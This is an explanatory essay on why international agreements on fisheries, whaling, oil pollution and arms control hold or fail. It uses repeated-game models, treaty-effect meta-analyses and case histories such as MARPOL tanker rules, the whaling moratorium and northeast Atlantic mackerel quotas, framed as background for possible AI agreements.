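# Why international agreements on fisheries, arms and other shared resources hold or fail, and what carries over to AI

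## What problem do these treaties solve, and what counts as success?

For more than a century, governments have signed treaties promising to take, build or release less than they otherwise could. These treaties limit catches of fish and whales, emissions of gases that thin the ozone layer, and stocks of warships, nuclear missiles and poison gas. Some of the promises held for decades. Governments broke others in secret, or kept them only until leaving looked better than staying. Diplomats and researchers who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this record for evidence of what might work.

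In nearly all the cases, every party gains if all hold back, but any single party gains more if it alone does not. Economists call it free-riding when a party benefits from the others' restraint without showing any.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this difficulty in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later made up the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. Here the players are two countries, and each chooses whether to restrain itself. The table gives their payoffs, with country A's first.

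| | B restrains itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual labels for the payoffs in the table are T (temptation) for the 5 a country gets by cheating alone, R (reward) for the 3 each gets when both hold back, P (punishment) for the 1 each gets when both cheat, and S (sucker) for the 0 a country gets by holding back alone. If B holds back, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by holding back. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by holding back. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give the same result, and signing a treaty does not by itself change the payoffs.

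What can alter the calculation is that countries meet again. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work through exactly these payoffs for a game without a fixed end. They use a discount factor, here δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. A low δ may mean impatience, or a real chance that the relationship will end soon. Suppose both countries follow a rule called grim trigger: restrain yourself as long as everyone has done so, and after any breach never do so again. Then the two courses open to each country are worth

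- keeping the agreement: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ)
- cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1−δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. A larger temptation payoff, T, raises this threshold. If T is 10 instead of 5, δ must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

This assumes that the other side notices a breach at once. If cheating goes unnoticed for L rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every round afterwards, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5. For L = 1, this is the result above. For L = 3, δ must be at least about 0.79, and for L = 10, about 0.93. If a round is a year, a government with δ = 0.8 will keep the agreement if cheating is detected after three years (0.8³ is 0.51) and break it if detection takes four (0.8⁴ is 0.41). Slow detection can therefore undo an agreement even when the payoffs and the parties' patience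 stay the same. Much of the value of verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on compliance, comes from reducing L. Between military rivals, inspection also carries a risk, because access that proves compliance may expose secrets.

Meeting the threshold makes lasting restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Jackson and colleagues point out that two countries that cheat in every round forever are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by holding back alone. And if both know which round is the last, the argument for restraint fails. Neither has a future to protect in the last round, so both cheat in it, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the "perverse unimportance of repetition". Yet Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not cheat in every one of their hundred rounds.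 John Nash, who commented on the experiment, attributed this to human players' inability to reason backwards through so many moves.

### Fish and missiles

A fishery has the same incentives with many more players. It is a common-pool resource: many people can draw on it, and what each takes leaves less for the rest. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, give forests and the atmosphere as other examples. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with a story about herders on an open pasture. Each herder keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a share of the damage. If ten herders share the damage equally, a cow that earns its owner 100 and does 500 of damage costs him only 50, so he adds it, and the others do the same. Hardin called the outcome the "tragedy of the commons" and thought it inevitable where access was free.

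The pasture differs from the two-country game in how much restraint is best for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the group does best well short of total abstention, because nobody benefits from an unused pasture. The parties to a fishing treaty therefore look for a limit rather than a ban. Because fish stocks regrow, a stock they have run down may recover if they later keep to a limit.

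Hardin's critics studied real commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) that many communities free to manage their own forests and inshore fisheries did so successfully over long periods, while others failed. A theory that predicts ruin for all of them cannot explain the difference. Ostrom drew a list of design principles from such cases. The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* begins with clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suit local conditions and match what people put in to what they take out, a say for most of those affected in changing the rules, and monitors who watch both the resource and the users. In terms of the game, boundaries keep out newcomers who would take the gains from others' restraint, and monitoring reveals breaches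 sooner.

Villages meet these conditions more easily than states do. Villagers can see each other's nets and turn strangers away. On the high seas, fish cross any boundary states draw, and fleets can arrive from countries that never joined the agreement. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues count large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage. Researchers dispute how much carries over from villages to states. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the same logic applies at both scales, so findings from small settings bear on international cooperation. *Design Principles for Global Commons*, which also covers the risks of emerging technologies, finds that the principles transfer fairly well but need modification. These positions are compatible, because states need boundaries and monitors for the same reasons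 villagers do but find them much harder to establish.

An arms race has few players, which makes agreement easier. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from a Washington think tank, finds that limits on weapons are more feasible when fewer countries have to agree, and that the United States and the Soviet Union managed several despite their hostility. But an arms race is harder to control than a fishery because a fishing nation cares mostly about its own catch, while a military power also cares whether its rival is gaining on it.

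The payoffs above show how much this matters if each country subtracts from its own payoff some fraction of the other's. If the fraction is zero, δ must be at least 0.5, as before. If it is one half, δ must be at least 0.78. If each country counts the other's gain entirely as its own loss, δ would have to be 1, and no agreement can hold, because mutual restraint leaves the same gap between the two as mutual arming. Real rivals are rarely in that position, since restraint saves both of them money and both would rather avoid a war.

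### What arms control is for

Unlike fishing nations, which can at least agree that they want fish, parties to an arms agreement may want different things from it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims and traces each to a theory of what causes war. People who blame arms industries and the militarist culture around them want disarmament, meaning fewer weapons and weaker institutions for making them. Those who blame particular weapons want stability, meaning limits on weapons that reward striking first, so that neither side feels pressure to attack early in a crisis. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning an agreement that restricts the dangerous state more than its opponents.

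Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against each other's missiles. Two American officials supported the same strict limits for opposite reasons. Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency, thought that missile defences would upset the nuclear balance. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, thought that American technology would produce the better system and at first wanted to build it. But in August 1969 the Senate approved its first phase only on the vice-president's casting vote, and Laird then supported strict limits as a way to hold the Soviets to the level of defence that Congress would pay for.

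Laird's side also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which let a party leave lawfully after giving notice if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In December 2001, when the technology was more advanced, the United States announced that it would use the clause. People who had valued the treaty for stability saw this as a betrayal. On Maurer's reading, the treaty had succeeded for those who had wanted advantage, because it had stalled the other side's programme for nearly thirty years.

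### How a treaty binds

States join treaties by consent, under rules largely codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A government that signs a treaty subject to ratification declares that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification binds it, and often requires domestic approval; in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree. A state that signs may never ratify. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) mentions the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States had signed but not ratified. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state.

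No higher authority can make the parties comply. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto, is responsible for enforcing its judgments. After the court ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

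Any punishment therefore comes from the other parties. They can stop complying themselves, link the breach to another issue the offender cares about, or impose trade measures. CNAS finds that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime, and that rivals have sometimes held back by tacit understanding without a treaty. An agreement between great powers has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each must prefer to keep it, given what the others will do if it leaves or cheats. This is easier to arrange between two countries than among fifty, where retaliation against one cheat may hurt everyone who complied.

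### Four measures of success

Saying that a treaty "worked" can mean that states signed it, that they obeyed it, that it required them to do more than they would have done anyway, or that it achieved its purpose. Treaties that meet one of these standards fail another more often than one might expect.

The number of signatures alone is a poor measure of a treaty's success. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by CNAS, observes that one could hardly call a weapons ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not.

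Compliance alone is a poor test of whether a treaty works. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", but Raustiala points out that if rules merely describe what states do anyway, states will obey them perfectly and the rules will have no effect. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total quota at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so the quotas changed almost nothing. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After 1991 the former Soviet states complied fully with many environmental treaties because their factories had closed.

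*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a treaty's "depth" to mean how much governments must change their behaviour to comply, compared with how they would act if there were no treaty. The paper responds to scholars who had found high compliance with little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that breaches come mostly from vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and that the remedy is help and consultation. The paper replies that states choose which treaties to make, so compliance may be high because they chose treaties that require little change.

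In their model of a tariff treaty, two states start from tariffs of 100 percent, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37 percent. On this account, deep treaties need heavy penalties, and states that cannot arrange them settle for shallow treaties and obey those. The US–Soviet SALT II agreement of 1979 fits this account because it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985.

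The treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War fit this pattern less well, since they were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because their depth is measured against the arms production of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That doubt is reasonable, but it also shows a weakness of depth as a measure, since it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

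People usually want to know whether a treaty achieved its purpose, and a treaty that states often break can still do well by this measure. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but they drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles broke federal ozone limits on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and, by an official estimate, on fewer than 60 in 1999, so its air was much cleaner even though it was still in breach. Raustiala settles for a narrower test, whether a rule brought about a desired change in behaviour, because so many other causes affect the underlying problem. Success is easier to measure for a fishery, where one can count the fish, than for arms control, which often aims to prevent a war. Maurer finds scholars deeply divided over whether adjusting the balance of offensive and defensive weapons by treaty has made the world safer.

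## How often do international agreements achieve their purpose?

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few of them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered all the statistical evaluations they could find. Steven Hoffman, who led the project, writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

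Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no measurable effect overall. Co-author Mathieu Poirier answered "Not really" to the title question of a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*

### What the pooled result measures

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare the results, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic and recorded whether the change was in the treaty's intended direction. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its Z-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

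The Z-statistic shows how confident one can be that a treaty has an effect, not how large the effect is. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and another cuts torture by 20 percent, with a standard error of 15 points. The trade treaty has a Z-statistic of 4. The torture treaty has one of only 1.3, which falls short of significance, although its estimated effect is ten times as large. Trade economists can detect small effects because they have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, but nobody has comparable data on secret weapons programmes.

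*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, concedes that many treaties outside trade have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. The title states only the first of these very different possibilities.

*Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) also supports the finding on trade. It combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). On average, the estimates show that membership increases trade, though they vary widely and some are negative. Those 71 papers cover a single trade regime, while Hoffman and colleagues could pool only 82 studies on treaties of every kind.

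Some of the results for particular treaties are odd. Among the studies of social outcomes and civil liberties, two of the largest intended effects were for GATT, which was linked to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record of any treaty, including an increase in child labour. The convention's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it and researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. Poirier and Hoffman offer a possible explanation for the poor record, suggesting that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face little penalty for breaking them.

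### The problem of who signs

Governments choose which treaties to join, so comparing members with non-members can be misleading. Suppose that 40 of 100 countries are going to close their dirtiest power stations with or without a treaty. All 40 join a treaty that requires the closures, along with 10 others that never comply. Then 80 percent of members close the stations and no non-member does, although the treaty has changed nothing. The comparison can also make a useful treaty look harmful, if the governments with the worst records sign to improve their image.

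In 2005, political scientists argued over whether Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter changes how governments behave. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted it imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein objected that the article mainly screened countries, because those that accepted it were likely to behave that way anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins agreed that this selection was a real problem but replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not refute constraint. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method. Specialists disagreed this much about one article of one treaty, so a pooled result for dozens of treaties deserves some caution.

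Treaties also differ in how hard their problems are to solve. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, describes a scale from "benign" problems, where the parties want the same thing, to "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers put ozone depletion near the benign end for the European Community. Salt pollution in a river is more malign, because the upstream state causes it and the downstream state suffers. A treaty that achieves little on a malign problem may still be better designed than one that succeeds on a benign problem.

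The meta-analysis is a weak guide to arms control. It covers few security treaties, and it was limited to treaties among more than two countries, which excludes US–Soviet agreements such as the ABM Treaty. The project's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the areas to compare, but not security.

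### Do penalties make the difference?

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed this association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

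That is a lot to rest on a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already mean to keep. A treaty's text can also be a poor guide to how states enforce it. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling and any retaliation, and members used the official sanctions procedure only once. Yet between 1974 and 1994, according to Downs and colleagues, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT, and it did so without waiting for permission. When the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, members made approval of rulings and retaliation automatic unless all of them objected. (In 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a losing state could again stall a ruling by appealing.)

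In the repeated game, faster detection made an agreement easier to sustain because the other side always responded to a breach. Detecting a breach sooner makes little difference if nobody responds, which may explain why the result on transparency seems to conflict with the game.

Treaties from smaller forums tended to do better, perhaps because large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the WTO also had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not, though this may only reflect the result for trade treaties. Studies that measured effects from signing found larger ones than studies that started at ratification or entry into force. The team suggests that negotiating and signing may themselves change what governments regard as normal. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign after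 they had already begun to change their behaviour.

### Oversight in arms treaties

Arms agreements are rare, and many include no way to check whether states comply. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

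| Level | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, with no binding procedure |
| None | No oversight |

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. One of the article's headings describes this figure as the share of regulated weapons, but in the text it is a share of treaties. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the US–Russian New START treaty, expired in February 2026.

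The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Some of its categories look loose. For example, it lists the SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, although the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their own satellites and other sensors. It also records what treaties provide for without testing whether those with more oversight worked better or lasted longer. Wan and colleagues argue that treaties without enforcement can do nothing to slow a collapse of trust, but New START and the INF Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, have both ended even though they provided for inspections.

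### What does high compliance prove?

Researchers who doubt that treaties need penalties can cite how seldom states break them. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes were the leading advocates of this view in the early 1990s. They attributed most breaches to poor drafting or lack of capacity rather than bad faith, and argued that a treaty needs only enough compliance to protect the interests behind it. They valued transparency even without sanctions, because a government expects to gain less by cheating if it thinks it will be caught. They thought retaliation was a poor tool because it can start a long feud and only major powers can impose sanctions alone.

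Downs and colleagues reply that a high rate of compliance with shallow treaties does not show that deep ones would survive without penalties. They compare the evidence to a survey of school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues considered even the 1987 ozone treaty shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

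Some researchers consider breaches better evidence than compliance, and many breaches look deliberate. The European Community subsidised wheat flour and pasta in violation of GATT, and few governments claimed that anyone had misunderstood the rules. Farmers and manufacturers wanted protection, and politicians gained by providing it. Politicians may prefer moderate penalties, high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let their own governments cheat when an important industry demands it. If so, advice and technical help will not solve the problem, and governments have a reason to leave enforcement weak.

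To reach consensus on the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, governments dropped any meaningful restriction on dumping. They provided no way to enforce the weak limits that remained, and pollution increased. Still, Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They object that governments do not know how to bring about such changes deliberately.

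Both sides of the dispute expect few breaches, so counting breaches cannot show which side is right. A better test would compare differently designed rules that bind the same countries at the same time.

### The tanker experiment

Oil tankers provided something close to that test. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out others, and dump the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left in the tanks at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. The world's tankers were dumping a million tons or more a year.

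The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, has two sets of rules against tankers discharging oil at sea. One limits what captains may discharge over a whole voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which for the average tanker is about 7 tons instead of 400. The other requires owners to install equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 needed both separate ballast tanks, which keep the ballast water from touching the oil, and systems that wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Those built before 1980 needed only one of the two.

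| Rule | Who could detect a breach | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detected it |
| No more than 60 litres per mile farther out | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the flag state, where the owner had registered the ship |
| No more than 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting states, if a ship arrived with clean tanks | Courts of the detecting state or the flag state |
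| Required equipment | Inspectors in any port, or during construction | The detecting state, which could prosecute or detain the ship |

A patrol had to catch a ship while it was discharging oil, and on the high seas it could only refer the case to the flag state, which might have a shipping industry to protect. Exporting states could spot suspiciously clean tanks, but had little to gain from delaying ships that had come to collect their oil. Inspectors could check whether a ship had the equipment whenever it was in port, and the port state did not need the flag state's help.

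*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found much higher compliance with rules on oil tanker equipment than with limits on oil discharges, although both covered the same countries over the same period and tanker owners had strong financial reasons to break either. According to Downs and colleagues, discharges from 1954 to 1978 were three to thirty times the legal limit or more, while compliance with the later equipment rules was almost perfect.

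The industry's preferences would have suggested that owners would obey the discharge limits rather than the equipment rules. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 per voyage, though an independent owner carrying another company's oil had less reason to care about that saving. The equipment rule that owners obeyed was therefore a deep one, in that it made them spend money they would otherwise have kept.

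Both sides of the dispute over compliance can cite this case. The equipment rules made breaches easy to see, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. They also made breaches expensive. Downs and colleagues stress that a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Because detection and punishment improved together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The rules also reduced the opportunities to cheat, since a captain could decide to dump oil on every voyage, while an owner mostly had to decide about ballast tanks once, when ordering the ship.

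The comparison also doesn't explain how states came to accept such a costly rule. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which cared far more about the environment and had much more power over other countries. The United States had proposed double hulls, which were even more expensive, and the shipping states accepted separate ballast tanks largely to avoid them. A group of small coastal states might have failed to get the same equipment rule accepted.

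## Why do fishing agreements so often fail to protect fish, and when do stocks recover?

Unlike tanker owners who had installed separate ballast tanks, fishing fleets are tempted to cheat every season. Their governments also have to agree on a total catch and on each country's share of it. Scientists can advise on the total, but the shares determine who earns the money, and disputes over them repeatedly cause fishing agreements to fail.

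### Shares that add up to more than the total

Fisheries scientists often start from a simple equation for how much a stock of fish grows in a year:

growth = rS(1 − S/K)

Here S is the weight of fish in the sea, K is the most the sea can support, and r is the rate at which a very small stock would grow. A stock adds little weight when it is small, because few fish are breeding, or when it is near K, because food runs short. Growth peaks at half of K, where it equals rK/4. If r is 0.4 and K is 1,000,000 tonnes, the most that fleets can catch indefinitely is 100,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500,000 tonnes.

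Suppose five countries share this stock and all accept the scientists' total of 100,000 tonnes. They claim 35, 30, 25, 20 and 20 percent of it, and each sets its own quota to match its claim. The quotas add up to 130,000 tonnes. Each year's stock is then the previous year's stock plus growth minus 130,000. In thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Stock at start | Growth | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 130 |
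| 2 | 470 | 100 | 130 |
| 3 | 440 | 99 | 130 |
| 4 | 408 | 97 | 130 |
| 5 | 375 | 94 | 130 |
| 6 | 339 | 90 | 130 |
| 7 | 298 | 84 | 130 |
| 8 | 252 | 75 | 130 |
| 9 | 197 | 63 | 130 |
| 10 | 130 | 45 | 130 |
| 11 | 46 | 18 | all that is left |

The stock shrinks by 30,000 tonnes in the first year and 85,000 in the tenth. Landings stay at 130,000 tonnes throughout, so anyone who looks only at landings sees nothing wrong until year 11, when the fleets can't catch even half their quotas. No country has rejected the scientific total. A country that gave up its entire 20,000 tonnes would only delay the collapse, because the other four would still be taking more than the stock can replace.

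Delay also forces countries to make deeper cuts. At the start of year 6, cutting the catch to 100,000 tonnes no longer works, because the stock grows by only 90,000. A cut to 50,000 brings the stock back above half a million tonnes in four years. If the countries wait until year 11, they have to stop fishing for nine years. Real stocks are less predictable than this, since growth varies with food and temperature, and some stocks stay low long after fishing stops.

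### Whales

The 1946 whaling convention limited the total catch but did not divide it into shares. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which the convention created, limited the Antarctic catch to about 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in line with the oil they yielded. Each expedition could take as much as it liked until the combined catch reached the limit, so companies bought faster boats, and the season shrank from nearly four months just after the war to about two in the early 1950s.

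The unit was especially bad for the rarest species. As blue whales became scarce, crews made their living from fin whales and still shot any blue whale they came across. A separate limit for each species would have stopped that, but the IWC kept the unit until 1972. The Netherlands and Norway left in 1959 in a quarrel over quotas, and for two seasons the Antarctic had no agreed catch limit. The whaling countries settled national shares in 1962, when far fewer whales were left.

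Until international observers joined the fleets in 1972, the inspectors on each whaling factory ship worked for the ship's own government. Soviet fleets reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the southern hemisphere after the Second World War but killed more than 48,000. Other governments learned the scale of the misreporting only in the 1990s, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and former whaling scientists disclosed the real figures. In the repeated-game model, when cheating stays hidden that long, the threat of retaliation can't sustain restraint unless governments value future catches almost as much as present ones.

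Killing every whale can also be more profitable than conserving them, as the mathematician Colin Clark explained in 1973. If catching costs nothing and prices stay constant, a single owner of a stock earns most by keeping it at (K/2)(1 − i/r), where i is the rate of interest. For the fish in the table, with interest at 5 percent, that is 437,500 tonnes, a healthy stock. For a whale population that grows by at most 4 percent a year, the result is negative, so the owner earns most by killing every whale and investing the proceeds. The last whales are expensive to find, which gave them some protection. Agreement on shares might not have stopped companies that reasoned this way from wiping out the whales.

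In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Many of the countries that voted in favour had stopped whaling or had never done it. Under the convention, a member can exempt itself from a decision by objecting to it, without having to leave. Norway objected and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan dropped its objection after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters, and then issued its whalers permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research, and in 2019 Japan left the IWC to hunt in its own waters. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium.

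Humpbacks in the southwest Atlantic have nonetheless grown from a few hundred to about 25,000. The moratorium served its purpose well for several species, though it required little of most of the countries that voted for it, and whale oil had lost most of its market by the time of the vote.

### Cod, turbot and the 200-mile line

During the 1970s coastal states reduced the number of countries that had to agree by claiming exclusive fishing rights out to 200 nautical miles. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea confirmed those rights. About nine-tenths of the world's marine catch came from waters inside these zones. Like Ostrom's village commons, and unlike the high seas, these waters now had a boundary.

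A boundary keeps foreign fleets out but does not stop the country inside it from overfishing. Canada declared its zone in 1977 and pushed most foreign trawlers off the cod grounds east of Newfoundland, where catches had peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. It then built up its own fleet. Government scientists overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers kept finding dense shoals while the fish disappeared elsewhere. In July 1992 Canada closed the fishery, and about 30,000 jobs were lost. The cod did not recover as the equation would predict, and when Canada reopened a commercial fishery in 2024 it allowed a catch of only 18,000 tonnes.

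Two ends of the Grand Banks, the "nose" and the "tail", lie outside the Canadian zone. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) sets quotas there, and it too has an objection procedure. After Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, the Community objected repeatedly and set itself quotas several times larger than NAFO had allotted. Canadian politicians blamed the cod collapse on this fishing. But most of the northern cod lived inside the Canadian zone, so foreign trawlers can explain only part of the collapse.

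The fleets that had lost the cod moved on to turbot (Greenland halibut). For 1995, NAFO set a total catch limit of 27,000 tonnes. By a single vote, members gave Canada about 60 percent of it and the European Union (EU) about 13 percent, although Spanish boats had done most of the recent fishing. The EU objected and claimed 69 percent. In March, a Canadian patrol vessel fired across the bow of a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, and seized it about 245 miles from the coast. The two sides settled within weeks. The EU got a larger share than NAFO had voted to give it, and both sides accepted an observer on every vessel.

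Canada had acted outside the law as most other states understood it, and Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice, which found that it had no jurisdiction. The seizure produced better monitoring than years of meetings had, which is uncomfortable for advocates of treaties. But the settlement also dealt with the grievance behind the objection, since a government has a reason to opt out when a vote gives its fleet much less than the fleet has been catching.

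### Pollock in the Donut Hole

The 200-mile zones of the United States and Russia surround a patch of international water in the middle of the Bering Sea. Fishermen call the patch the Donut Hole. Trawlers from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China gathered there in the 1980s to catch pollock after being shut out of the coastal zones. Their catch fell from roughly 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 to under 300,000 in 1991 and about 10,000 in 1992.

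Only then did the countries stop. They suspended fishing for 1993 and 1994, and in June 1994 the four fishing states signed a convention with the United States and Russia. It is strict on paper, with observers, satellite transmitters and a ban on fishing until the stock in the wider basin reaches 1.67 million tonnes. The stock has never reached that level, and the fishery remains closed. Compliance has been close to perfect because there are hardly any fish to cheat for, which is why Downs and colleagues would call the treaty shallow in practice. (States closed the central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing before any fleet had arrived.)

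### Mackerel: an accepted total and no agreed shares

The mackerel fishery in the northeast Atlantic most closely resembles the example of the five countries. Governments there take advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), Iceland landed 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008, as mackerel spread into its waters in summer. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. Countries with a long history in the fishery wanted shares based on past catches, while Iceland wanted shares based on where the fish now spend their time. The states have not agreed on a complete set of quotas since 2010.

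| Year | Advised maximum (tonnes) | Sum of quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) |

Catches have exceeded advised levels by 39 percent on average since 2010. When shares depend on past catches, a country that overfishes gains both extra fish this year and a stronger claim next year. Europêche, the EU fishing industry's lobby, complains of this in Baird Maritime's *Europeche highlights critical need for mackerel sharing arrangement*.

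By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to about 2.7 million tonnes. ICES considers the stock's ability to replenish itself at risk below 3.1 million tonnes, and it advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, a cut of 70 percent. The EU proposed that limit to the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters. Most members opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025).

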